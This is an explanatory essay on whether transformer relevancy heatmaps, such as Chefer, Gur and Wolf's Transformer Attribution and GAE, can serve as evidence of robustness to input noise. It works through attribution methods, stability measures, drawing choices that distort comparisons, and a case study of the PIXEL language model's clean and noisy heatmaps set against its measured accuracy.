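# Can relevancy heatmaps show that a model is robust to input noise?

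## What is claimed when heatmaps are offered as evidence of robustness

An attribution map scores each part of an input (a pixel, a square patch of an image, a word) by how much it contributed to a machine-learning model's output. Plotting software usually lays the scores over the input as colours, often with red for the highest. Many authors call this picture a saliency map. People mostly use these maps to examine a single output, for example to check whether an image classifier that labelled a photograph "dog" relied on the dog or on the lawn around it. A relevancy heatmap is an attribution map made with the methods Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf published in 2021 for transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models and many image models.

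A model is robust to a kind of input noise if its answers stay correct when that noise is added to the input. Input noise here means a change that should not affect the right answer, such as random speckle on a photograph, blur, or a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin letter it resembles. The direct way to test robustness is to add the noise to many inputs and count the wrong answers.

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) says that a user needs to know whether a model's reasoning "is stable under changes in the image", and presents heatmaps as a way to find out. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz and colleagues, 2022) shows relevancy heatmaps for clean and noisy text next to its accuracy figures, and treats the similarity of the maps as "qualitative evidence" that its model, PIXEL, is robust to the noise.

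### The inference and what it assumes

In its plainest form the inference runs: the maps for a clean input and its noisy version look alike, so the model reached both answers in the same way, so its predictions are robust to the noise. It rests on four assumptions:

- The map reports what the model's output depends on.
- The two maps really are alike.
- Like maps mean like predictions.
- The few inputs in the figure stand for all the others.

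Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

The best-known doubts about whether heatmaps reflect the model come from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They found that some methods produce maps that depend neither on the model nor on the data it learned from, and they compare this to edge detection, an image-processing routine that traces outlines without a model. Because outlines survive a fair amount of noise, a map that mostly traces them would look the same before and after noise is added, however badly the model did. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the test tasks had a confounder and that some of the results may be artefacts of it. But they also describe evaluation beyond visual inspection as an unsolved problem, so their reply doesn't support judging maps by eye.

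Whether two maps count as similar depends on how they are compared. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) revisits the same experiments, in which Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from a trained network with maps from the network after scrambling its weights. Some numerical measures distinguished the two sets even where the maps looked very similar. Similarity also has to be judged against a baseline, such as how similar the maps of two unrelated photographs are. If a method tends to highlight the middle of the picture, even those maps will look fairly similar, so similarity between the maps of a clean image and a noisy one is weak evidence of robustness.

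Similar heatmaps are weaker evidence of similar predictions than they appear, because a heatmap shows which parts of the input were relevant to a prediction but not what the prediction was. For the sentences "A man is sleeping" and "A man is awake", the words "sleeping" and "awake" ought to score highly when a model outputs "contradiction". They could well score just as highly if the model wrongly output "entailment" (meaning that the first sentence implies the second).

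What a figure with two or three examples shows depends heavily on which examples are chosen. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested three image networks on noisy pictures from 16 classes. One of them, ResNet-152, labelled almost every picture with strong noise "bottle". A figure using a picture of a bottle would have shown a correct answer and made the network seem unaffected by the noise.

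Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how often researchers check such readings. In papers on game-playing programs, they found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence, and only three came with further or more direct experimental support. One popular claim concerns Breakout, a game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. It holds that the program has learned to aim at gaps in the wall, because the map is bright around a gap. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, the bright pattern did not carry over to the gap's new position. Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, describe the same difficulty in general terms. They say a good explanation should cover as much of the variation in a model's output as possible, but it is hard to measure how much a heatmap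 covers.

### From patches to an answer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In most language models, a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list, while in an image model it is usually a square patch of the image. PIXEL is a language model built like an image model. It draws text as a strip 16 pixels high and cuts the strip into up to 529 square patches. It turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers, also called an embedding), adds numbers that encode the patch's position, and puts an extra vector, named CLS, at the front. The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 layers.

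Each layer contains an operation called attention. For every token, attention computes a set of non-negative weights that sum to one over all the tokens in the sequence, then mixes information from those tokens in these proportions. With n tokens, the weights form an n-by-n table called the attention matrix, and each layer usually computes several of these tables in parallel. After the last layer, a small classifier turns the CLS vector, or an average of all the vectors, into one raw score per class, called a logit. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the model predicts the class with the highest logit.

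Two numbers describe what noise does to a prediction. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of its strongest rival. The flip rate is the share of noisy inputs on which the predicted class differs from the one for the clean input. Suppose a model sorts sentence pairs into three classes, and someone makes four noisy copies of one pair (the numbers are invented):

| Input | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Prediction | Margin |
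|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | contradiction | 1.5 |
| Copy A | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | contradiction | 0.2 |
| Copy B | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 | neutral | 0.3 |
| Copy C | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.5 | contradiction | 1.2 |
| Copy D | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | contradiction | 0.5 |

Only one of the four copies, B, flips, so the flip rate is 25%. The answer for copy A stays the same, but its margin drops from 1.5 to 0.2, so slightly more noise might flip the answer. A figure that set the clean input beside copy A would show the same answer twice, without showing the flip rate or the smaller margin.

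In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models that answer questions about images, under 19 types of image damage. They point out that a model can keep its answer while support for that answer weakens. They also found that mild damage sometimes raised accuracy even as it worsened the spread of probability over the options. Part of the reason is that an unstable model sometimes flips from a wrong answer to a right one, which raises accuracy but also adds to the flip rate.

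### Families of attribution map

Several common methods use gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one per pixel. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel's value increases by a tiny amount.

The simplest heatmap is the input gradient, which plots the slope of the model's output with respect to each pixel, or the size of that slope. It describes the model's response only to very small changes in the input, because the slopes change as the input does.

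Grad-CAM works on a late layer of a convolutional network, an older type of image model that slides small filters over the picture. That layer outputs coarse grids A₁, A₂ and so on, each showing where one learned feature occurs. According to *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020), Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class logit over each grid to get a weight αₖ, then forms the weighted sum Σ αₖAₖ. It sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image, so the map is blurry and shows only evidence in favour of the class.

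Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through the layers, giving each input feature a portion rᵢ so that f(x) = Σ rᵢ. Ras and colleagues distinguish this from gradient maps by separating relevance from sensitivity. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the input changed, while relevance is how strongly a feature connects to the output for the input as it is. A relevance map may therefore be accurate about the unaltered input and still give no direct information about what the model would do with a different one.

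Attention rollout estimates how much of each input token ends up in the final vector. It multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, adjusting for the part of each token that passes through a layer unmixed. It uses no gradients or class information, so it produces the same map for every class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf's relevancy heatmaps are class-specific because they combine attention with gradients.

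### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Prediction robustness is how often a model's answers stay correct, or stay the same, under noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) define both measures in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Let f be the classifier, x a clean input, y its correct label and c(x) the noisy version of x. The first measure is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over kinds of noise. The second is the probability that f(c(x)) = f(x), which is one minus the flip rate. (They call the flip rate "Flip Probability" and use "Flip Rate" for a version rescaled by an older network's score.) A classifier that answers "bird" to every input has a flip rate of zero, so the flip rate should be reported with accuracy.

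Map stability is a property of the maps: how similar the attribution maps of a clean input and its noisy version are. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites a common wording, "how similar the explanations are for similar instances". The oldest formal measure, which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed in 2018, takes the worst case near x of

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

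where e(x) is the map for x and x′ is a slightly altered copy. A large value means an unstable map. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, write out a condition that comes with it: only copies with the same predicted class as x enter the calculation. Their own three refinements, which compare the change in the map with the change in the input, in the model's internal vectors or in its logits, all keep that condition. A score with this filter cannot serve as evidence that predictions survive noise, because it throws out the cases in which they did not.

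The stability of a heatmap also depends on the method used to produce it. Agarwal and colleagues ran seven methods on the same trained models and found that some produced more stable maps than others. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on average. Switching methods can therefore make the maps more stable without any change to the model.

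Faithfulness is how accurately a map shows what the output actually depends on. Eshghi and colleagues warn that a sharp-looking map can be unfaithful. Faithfulness can also conflict with stability. A map that is the same for every input is perfectly stable but uninformative, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that a map *should* change wherever the model's behaviour changes. By that standard, steady maps from a model whose answers flip would count against the maps.

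The remaining property, stability of internal representations, concerns the vectors inside the network, which can differ considerably even when the answer is the same. In a toy example from Agarwal and colleagues, a small network assigned slightly altered copies of a point to the same class as the original, but the internal vectors of some copies were far from the original's and close to those of the opposite class.

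Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured this property in six large image models from OpenAI and Meta. For each image, they made a range of edited versions and found the smallest ball that contains all the resulting embeddings. A radius of 0 means that the edits don't change the embedding, and a radius of 1 means that the embeddings scatter evenly in all directions. The models were generally not robust by this measure. Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy on the edited images and found that average accuracy was roughly a linear function of the robustness score. This is some evidence that the radius predicts accuracy, at least for these models and edits. The similarity of two heatmaps would also have to be shown to track measured accuracy before it could be used as a predictor.

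### Kinds of noise

Random noise changes each pixel or character by chance. Common corruptions include random noise and other damage that occurs in ordinary use, such as blur, fog, low contrast and compression. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to cause an error.

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption robustness as average accuracy over the corruptions a model is likely to meet, and adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy that any change δ below a set size can produce. A high average doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy in the worst case, because a thousand random changes may all miss the one direction in which a tiny step flips the answer.

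Training a model to withstand the worst small changes does not always help it cope with ordinary damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against adversarial changes also steadied predictions under common ones. But *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports a case where training on adversarial examples cut accuracy under severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. Their explanation is that such training, like training on random noise, pushes a model away from fine detail and towards broad patterns of light and dark. That helps against speckle, which spoils fine detail, and hurts under fog or contrast change, which spoil the broad patterns. They acknowledge that this account has gaps. When they trained a model on noise with the same mix of fine and coarse variation as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest real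 fog fell from about 74% to 46%.

Training a network on one type of noise can fail to make it robust to another, even a similar one. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and tested it on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much the same to people, but the network's accuracy on uniform noise was no better than guessing.

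Newer and much larger models show the unevenness in another form. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images under 133 settings of image damage. On a test of visual questions, a severe change of brightness lowered the accuracy of nine models by 1.6 percentage points on average, while the mildest setting of glass blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1. Enlarging and resampling the image lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. How bad the damage looks to a person was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. So a pair of heatmaps made with one kind of noise at one strength can, at most, be evidence about robustness to that kind at that strength.

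## How a relevancy heatmap is computed

The method used to compute a pair of heatmaps also affects what they can show. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020; presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2021) introduced a method that later papers call Transformer Attribution. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021; presented at ICCV that year) introduced a simpler method that covers more kinds of transformer, usually called GAE, for Generic Attention Explainability. Both methods produce one score per token.

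In a transformer, each head in an attention layer computes one attention matrix. Each token has a value in every head, which is a vector that other tokens receive in proportion to their attention weights. A feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately. Skip connections add the input of each attention and feed-forward layer to its output, so they carry a token's earlier contents forward along with whatever the layer adds.

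### Transformer Attribution

Chefer and colleagues argue that attention weights alone make a poor heatmap because they leave out the values and every layer other than attention. Attention rollout also leaves these out, and it can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Transformer Attribution instead works backwards from the output, using a modified form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

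The user picks a target class, which need not be the class the model predicted. The target's output starts with a relevance of 1 and every other class with 0. Each layer then passes relevance from its outputs to its inputs. If Lᵢ is the layer's i-th output and Rᵢ its relevance, input xⱼ receives

Rⱼ = Σᵢ xⱼ · (∂Lᵢ/∂xⱼ) · Rᵢ / Lᵢ.

In a layer that only multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, xⱼ · ∂Lᵢ/∂xⱼ is xⱼ's contribution to Lᵢ. Suppose an output of 5 is the sum of 3 from one input and 2 from another. If the output's relevance is 1, the inputs receive 0.6 and 0.4, and the total is still 1. This property, called conservation, is the main attraction of LRP.

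Transformers cause trouble for this rule in several places:

- Standard LRP assumes that layers never output negative numbers, but those of a transformer do. Transformer Attribution counts only the pairs of input and weight whose product is not negative.
- A skip connection adds two numbers that may nearly cancel. If 1,000 and −999 add up to 1, a relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999. The sum is right, but the scores have exploded.
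- Attention multiplies two computed tables, the weights and the values. The rule gives each of them the full relevance, so the total doubles.

For skip connections and attention, the method rescales the two shares so that they add up to the relevance that came in, each in proportion to its absolute size. In the example with 1,000 and −999, each number ends up with about 0.5, so the negative share becomes positive.

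Each attention matrix A now has a relevance table Rᴬ and a gradient table ∇A, both the same shape as A. Each entry of ∇A is the rate at which the target's score changes as the corresponding attention weight increases. The method multiplies the two tables entry by entry, sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) to represent the skip connection. It then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does. The CLS token's row of the final matrix contains the heatmap.

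### Generic Attention Explainability

GAE leaves out the backward pass of relevance and uses only A and ∇A from each attention layer. It keeps a running table R with one row and one column per token, in which row m holds the relevance of every token to token m. R starts as the identity matrix, because before any attention each token contains only its own information. Then, for each layer from the input to the output, GAE computes

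Ā = E_h((∇A ⊙ A)⁺)

and updates the table:

R ← R + ĀR.

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero, and E_h averages over the heads. Chefer and colleagues use the gradients as weights in that average because heads differ in importance and a plain average would distort the map.

After two layers, the table is R = I + Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₂Ā₁. Ā₁ and Ā₂ cover information that moved between tokens in a single layer, while Ā₂Ā₁ covers information that moved from one token to a second in layer 1 and on to a third in layer 2. For a 12-layer model, R has a term for every possible route through the layers.

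To draw the heatmap for a classifier, the user takes the CLS row of R, drops the entries for CLS and any separator tokens, arranges the rest in the grid of patches, and stretches the grid to the size of the image. A model that classifies from the average of all its final vectors has no single row to use, so the user has to choose another way to get a heatmap from R.

For a model with self-attention only, such as an image classifier, the two methods differ only in that Transformer Attribution uses Rᴬ where GAE uses A. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) therefore groups GAE with the methods that multiply attention by its gradient. The methods differ more in practice, because GAE needs a few lines of code attached to the attention layers, while LRP needs a special version of every layer in the network.

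Some models for images and text put both kinds of token in one sequence, and the self-attention rule covers them as it stands. Others use co-attention, in which text tokens draw on image tokens and the reverse. GAE then keeps four tables: text to text, image to image, and one for each direction between them. The tables within a modality start as the identity matrix, and those between modalities start at zero, because text and image have not yet mixed. When text tokens draw on image tokens, the update also takes in what each side has already gathered from its own kind:

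Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + (R̄ᵗᵗ)ᵀ Ā R̄ⁱⁱ,

where t stands for text, i for image, and the raised T for swapping rows and columns. The bars on R̄ᵗᵗ and R̄ⁱⁱ mark a normalisation. Gradients tend to make the gathered scores small next to the ones on the diagonal, so GAE scales each row of gathered scores to sum to one before it applies the rule. A further rule adds to the text table any text information that comes back by way of the image.

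Models that write text need one map for each token they produce. Ben-Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024) timed this in *FastRM* for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. On one data-centre graphics processor, computing GAE maps took about 15 seconds for a 10-token answer and about 14 minutes for a 100-token answer. At that speed, making maps for hundreds of inputs and their noisy copies takes a long time.

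### One layer worked by hand

A simple example is a model with one attention layer, one head and no feed-forward layer, whose CLS token attends to three patches. We simplify the arithmetic by treating each patch's value as a single number, the amount it adds to the logit of class c per unit of attention.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value for class c | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
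| Contribution (weight × value) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Share of the total | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The logit is 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 1.55. Raising the first attention weight slightly would raise the logit by twice as much, so the gradient for patch 1 is 2, which is the patch's value. The gradients for the other patches also equal their values. The table ∇A ⊙ A therefore contains exactly the contributions, and GAE's CLS row is (1.2, 0.3, 0.05) once the entry for CLS itself is removed. Dividing by 1.55 gives the normalised map, about (0.77, 0.19, 0.03).

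A raw attention map would have shown (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The relevancy map is more concentrated on patch 1 because that patch has the largest weight and the largest value.

In this small model, the contributions add up exactly to the logit. Real models have many layers, and their logits are not simple weighted sums. A gradient therefore describes only the effect of a very small change in an attention weight, and the scores in the CLS row need not add up to the logit. Noise can also alter the weights or the values, since both depend on the input.

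### What the procedure discards

**Negative contributions.** If the value of patch 3 changes from 0.5 to −4, its contribution becomes −0.4 and the logit drops to 1.1. GAE sets the −0.4 to zero, so the normalised map is (0.8, 0.2, 0), almost the same as before. Patch 3 has no colour, although it now affects the logit more than patch 2 does. A patch can therefore reduce the margin without appearing on the map.

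GAE sets negative contributions to zero before it averages over heads, so two heads that nearly cancel can still produce a bright patch in the heatmap. If one head contributes 0.5 and another −0.4 for the same pair of tokens, the plain average is 0.05, but GAE averages 0.5 and 0 and gets 0.25.

GAE has no term for feed-forward layers, so they influence the map only through the gradients that pass back through them to the attention layers. Transformer Attribution does send relevance through the feed-forward layers, but the tables it multiplies together to get the final map also come only from the attention layers. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues object that such maps explain only a fraction of the model, and cite research that located language models' factual knowledge in feed-forward layers. Early versions of LRP for transformers also left out the feed-forward blocks,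 according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

The raw contributions give some information about the logit's size, but rescaling them for display removes it. If all three original values double to 4, 2 and 1, the contributions become 2.4, 0.6 and 0.1 and the logit becomes 3.1, but the normalised map is still (0.77, 0.19, 0.03). The map also omits the logits of rival classes, so readers can't determine the margin from it.

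### Drawing choices that alter a comparison

Turning the CLS row into a printed figure requires several decisions, and any of them can create or hide a difference between two maps shown side by side.

The map depends on the target class. Suppose the example has another class, d, for which the patches have the values 0.5, 2 and 1. The attention weights are the same, so the contributions are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the logit is 1.0, and the map for d is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The brightest patch is now the second instead of the first, although the input has not changed. The model predicts c, because c's logit of 1.55 is larger than d's.

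Suppose noise then makes the model predict d. Software that always explains the predicted class will switch targets, and the two panels will show evidence for different answers. If the user keeps c as the target, the second panel will show evidence for an answer the model no longer gives, and it may well resemble the first. Either choice is valid, but readers need to know which one the figure uses to interpret similar maps. Text provides a clear example of how evidence depends on the target. In a film review that Chefer and colleagues examined, the language model BERT split "joyless" into "joy" and "less", which supported opposite verdicts.

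The choice of class doesn't affect attention rollout, which ignores the class, and it barely affected standard LRP in Chefer and colleagues' tests. A map that barely depends on the class can stay stable even when the model's answer changes.

**Scaling within each image.** Most plotting code rescales every map separately. The example's contributions look different under three common rules:

| Rule | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
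|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Divide by the maximum | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Subtract the minimum, then divide by the range | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Separate scaling makes a weak map look as strong as a strong one. Contributions of (0.12, 0.03, 0.005) give the same picture as (1.2, 0.3, 0.05) under all three rules. Separate scaling can also exaggerate small differences. Raw scores of 0.051, 0.050 and 0.049 are nearly equal, but the last rule turns them into 1, 0.5 and 0. Under the last two rules, a change in one patch's score can change how all the others look. If the score of patch 1 doubles to 2.4, patch 2 falls from 0.25 to about 0.13 after division by the maximum, even though its raw score is unchanged.

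Some methods keep negative scores, which represent evidence against a class. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) took absolute values and then scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, so that they could compare 13 methods on equal terms. Taking absolute values makes strong evidence against a class look the same as strong evidence for it.

A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches yields a 14 by 14 grid of 196 scores. Bilinear interpolation upsamples these to 50,176 pixels by blending neighbouring scores. The smooth result suggests much finer detail than the method produced. The heatmap can't show any change in what the model uses within a patch.

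The colour scale determines which scores a reader can see. For example, if a figure colours only the patches that score at least 30% of the maximum, the maps (1, 0.25, 0.04) and (1, 0.04, 0.25) look identical, because both show only patch 1.

Two relevancy heatmaps can look alike partly because most of each map is faint. Ben-Melech Stan and colleagues found that over 90% of image patches in LLaVA's GAE maps scored below 5% of the maximum. If that holds for each of two maps, at least 80% of the patches are that faint in both. The maps will match over most of their area even if their few bright patches are in different places.

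### How Chefer and colleagues tested the maps

Most of the evidence from 2021 comes from deletion tests. Chefer and colleagues made a heatmap for each of the 50,000 images in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The model was ViT-Base, a transformer for images. They then masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with those the map ranked highest, and recorded how accuracy fell. A good map should make it fall fast. They also ran the test in the opposite order, lowest-ranked pixels first, where accuracy should hold up. Each result is the area under the accuracy curve in percent, roughly the average accuracy during the masking. Chefer and colleagues repeated the test with GAE. The scores for maps of the predicted class were:

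| Method | Highest-ranked pixels first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked pixels first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Attention of the last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| LRP of the last attention layer | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| GAE | 17.32 | 54.61 |

The lead over rollout is about three points in one masking order and between one and two in the other. The difference between Chefer and colleagues' two methods is even smaller, and the better method changes with the masking order, so they concluded that LRP was unnecessary. Making the maps for the correct class instead of the predicted one improved Transformer Attribution's scores to 16.04 and 55.04. The whole improvement comes from images the model misclassified, because the two classes are the same for all the others.

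Chefer and colleagues also tested simplified versions of Transformer Attribution. Using only the attention layer nearest the output worsened the scores slightly, to 18.01 and 52.43. Using only a layer near the input worsened them much more, to 27.33 and 37.42. Most of the useful signal in this model came from the late layers, where each token holds information from many others.

A separate test compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of objects in 4,276 images. Transformer Attribution assigned 79.7% of pixels correctly to object or background, compared with 73.5% for rollout. This measures whether the colour falls on the object, not whether the map is faithful. If a model recognised cows by the grass around them, a faithful map would colour the grass and score badly.

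GAE's clearest gains came on models with co-attention, such as LXMERT, which answers questions about images. Over 10,000 questions, removing the highest-ranked image regions first gave an area of 51.10 with GAE, 52.75 with Transformer Attribution and 57.23 with rollout. The areas stayed high because the question remained intact, and the model could often guess the answer from it. On DETR, a model that draws boxes around objects, Chefer and colleagues turned the maps into object outlines and scored them by average precision. GAE reached 13.1, Transformer Attribution 7.2 and rollout 0.1. They lowered the required overlap with the true outline from 50% to 20% because the rival methods did little better than chance under a stricter rule. They also left out small objects.

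These results are good evidence that the maps rank patches better than the alternatives of the time did, subject to the known faults of deletion tests. They are not evidence that the maps are stable, because in the deletion tests Chefer and colleagues computed each map once, from the intact input, and never compared it with the map of an altered copy.

### How later work ranks them

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) described GAE's performance as state of the art and used it as a baseline for new variants of LRP. GAE also performed well when other researchers tested it on a larger model, LLaVA. Ben-Melech Stan and colleagues masked image patches for 10,000 questions and found that accuracy fell faster when they followed GAE's ranking than when they followed Grad-CAM's or a random order.

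AttnLRP, developed by Achtibat and colleagues, returns to full relevance propagation. It approximates the step that produces attention weights linearly around the current input, splits relevance equally between the attention weights and the values they multiply, and passes relevance through the feed-forward layers as well. It also keeps negative scores. Achtibat and colleagues criticise both 2021 methods for coarse maps with checkerboard patterns, and GAE for showing only positive evidence. They add that Transformer Attribution multiplies relevance by a gradient closely related to relevance, so its scores are closer to an average of squared relevance than to relevance itself. They report higher faithfulness than competing methods on vision transformers and several language models, including Llama 2 and Mixtral, though, as in 2021, the winning method's developers ran the comparison.

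Another doubt is whether the gradients are reliable. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that gradients in vision transformers are noisy. The study traced which internal features lead to a prediction and scored how much of the model's behaviour those features accounted for. Correcting the gradients raised that score from 74.2% to 94.1% for one model and from 52.2% to 82.3% for another. The study did not test heatmaps, but both of Chefer and colleagues' methods multiply by uncorrected gradients, so the same noise may well affect their heatmaps.

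In 2026, Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on 1,000 photographs, though neither Transformer Attribution nor GAE was among them. Their results for ViT-Base show how little map stability has to do with the quality of a map:

| Method | Share of maps whose peak lies in the object's box | Change in the map under small input changes (lower is steadier) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.94 |
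| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Rollout was the steadiest of the 13 methods on this model, about ten times as steady as AttnLRP. But its peak landed in the object's box hardly more often than a random point, which lands there 61% of the time. The 2021 methods also multiply matrices across layers but add gradients, so their stability can't be inferred from that of rollout or AttnLRP.

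Relevancy methods are also limited on newer types of transformer. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) point out that Transformer Attribution and AttnLRP conserve relevance only in models where every token can attend to every other. Many recent image models restrict attention to small windows or merge patches, and the published rules don't cover those steps. When they extended attention-aware LRP to such models without new rules, relevance shrank to zero in some and grew several times over in others. The faulty maps still located objects well, so the problem didn't show up in the usual scores.

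These results can't be combined into a single ranking. Eshghi and colleagues, who list both 2021 methods as their examples of relevance propagation for transformers, caution that numbers from different studies can't be compared because the studies measure faithfulness, localisation and robustness under different protocols. AttnLRP currently seems more faithful than GAE, based on its developers' evidence, but GAE is still easier to add to an existing model.

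## Published comparisons of clean and noisy heatmaps

The PIXEL paper is a useful test case because readers can compare the impression its heatmaps give with the accuracy Rust and colleagues measured.

### Why PIXEL should cope with look-alike letters

Rust and colleagues compared PIXEL with BERT, which breaks unfamiliar words into shorter pieces from a fixed list of tokens and uses a special "unknown" token for characters the list lacks. Replacing the Latin "e" in "Penguins" with its Cyrillic look-alike gives BERT a different sequence of tokens but barely changes the image PIXEL receives.

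To train PIXEL, Rust and colleagues rendered the text of English Wikipedia and a collection of books as images, hid a quarter of the image patches, and had the model redraw them. BERT was trained on roughly the same text. They then replaced the part of PIXEL that redraws patches with a classifier and fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on labelled examples of each task.

BERT was more accurate than PIXEL on clean English text. It labelled 97.2% of words with the right part of speech, compared with 96.7% for PIXEL. The gap was larger on MNLI, a standard test of natural language inference (sorting sentence pairs into contradiction, neutral and entailment), where BERT scored 84.0% and PIXEL 78.1%. PIXEL could therefore lose less accuracy than BERT under noise and still give fewer right answers.

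Rust and colleagues took the noise from Zeroé, a collection of spelling-level attacks, but replaced its visual attack with substitutions from Unicode's list of visually confusable characters. Most of the other nine kinds of noise they tested change how the text looks. Dropping vowels turns "Penguins are designed to be streamlined" into "Pngns r dsgnd to be stremlnd". Other attacks shuffle letters, insert stray symbols, imitate typing errors or remove the spaces between words. Reading pixels gives no obvious protection against these attacks, because they change the pixels too. The printed heatmaps cover only look-alike characters, the kind of noise that suits PIXEL best.

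### The three heatmaps

The figure has three panels, all from the inference task and all showing correct predictions:

| Panel | Look-alike substitution | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0% | contradiction |
| b | 80% | contradiction |
| c | 80% | entailment |

Only panels a and b allow a comparison of clean and noisy text for the same class, because panel c has no clean counterpart. Rust and colleagues don't say whether panels a and b show the same pair of sentences. If the pairs are different, some of the difference between the maps comes from the words rather than the noise.

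Rust and colleagues describe PIXEL's heatmaps as "similarly clear with and without noise" and conclude that the model is robust to noise. But two clear heatmaps can still highlight different words. Scaling each map separately also tends to make every map look clear.

The patches make it harder to tell which words a map highlights. For part-of-speech tagging, Rust and colleagues started each word on a new patch, so every patch belonged to one word. For sentence pairs, they drew the text with ordinary spacing, so a bright patch can contain the end of one word and the start of the next.

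### What the accuracy tests found

Rust and colleagues tested PIXEL and BERT on part-of-speech tagging and inference at three levels of noise. Most kinds of noise had little effect on either model's part-of-speech tagging. The exception was look-alike characters, which lowered BERT's accuracy to 38% while PIXEL's stayed above 92%. This is strong evidence that PIXEL is much more robust than BERT to look-alikes on this task.

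On inference, noise lowered the accuracy of both models by amounts that depended on the kind of noise, though PIXEL lost less than BERT at the higher noise levels. The heatmaps come from this task, on which PIXEL handled noise less well than on the other. Someone who saw only the heatmaps might conclude that noise has little effect on PIXEL's inference, but the measurements support only the weaker claim that noise usually affects PIXEL less than BERT on this task.

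The experiment has two further limits. First, Rust and colleagues added the noise during fine-tuning as well as testing, so the results don't show how PIXEL would handle look-alikes after training on clean text only. BERT was also fine-tuned on noisy text, which makes its fall to 38% more striking. Second, each accuracy curve comes from a single training run. One lucky run could explain a gap of a point or two, but a gap of more than 50 percentage points is much too large for that.

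Rust and colleagues caution that the robustness in the figure may depend on fine-tuning, because without it PIXEL can perform poorly on text that looks different from its training text. They also fine-tuned PIXEL separately on new fonts, including JournalDingbats1, which replaces every letter with a small icon of an object or animal. The effect of this font depended on the task. Part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 96.7% to 93.9%, but accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive fell from 89.6% to 72.9%.

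### What the figure adds to the scores

The figure has some value because it gives a concrete example of a measured result and could have exposed a problem that doesn't show up in accuracy scores. If the only bright patches had been on the black separator between the two sentences, or on the second sentence, readers would have had reason to suspect that PIXEL was guessing without comparing the sentences.

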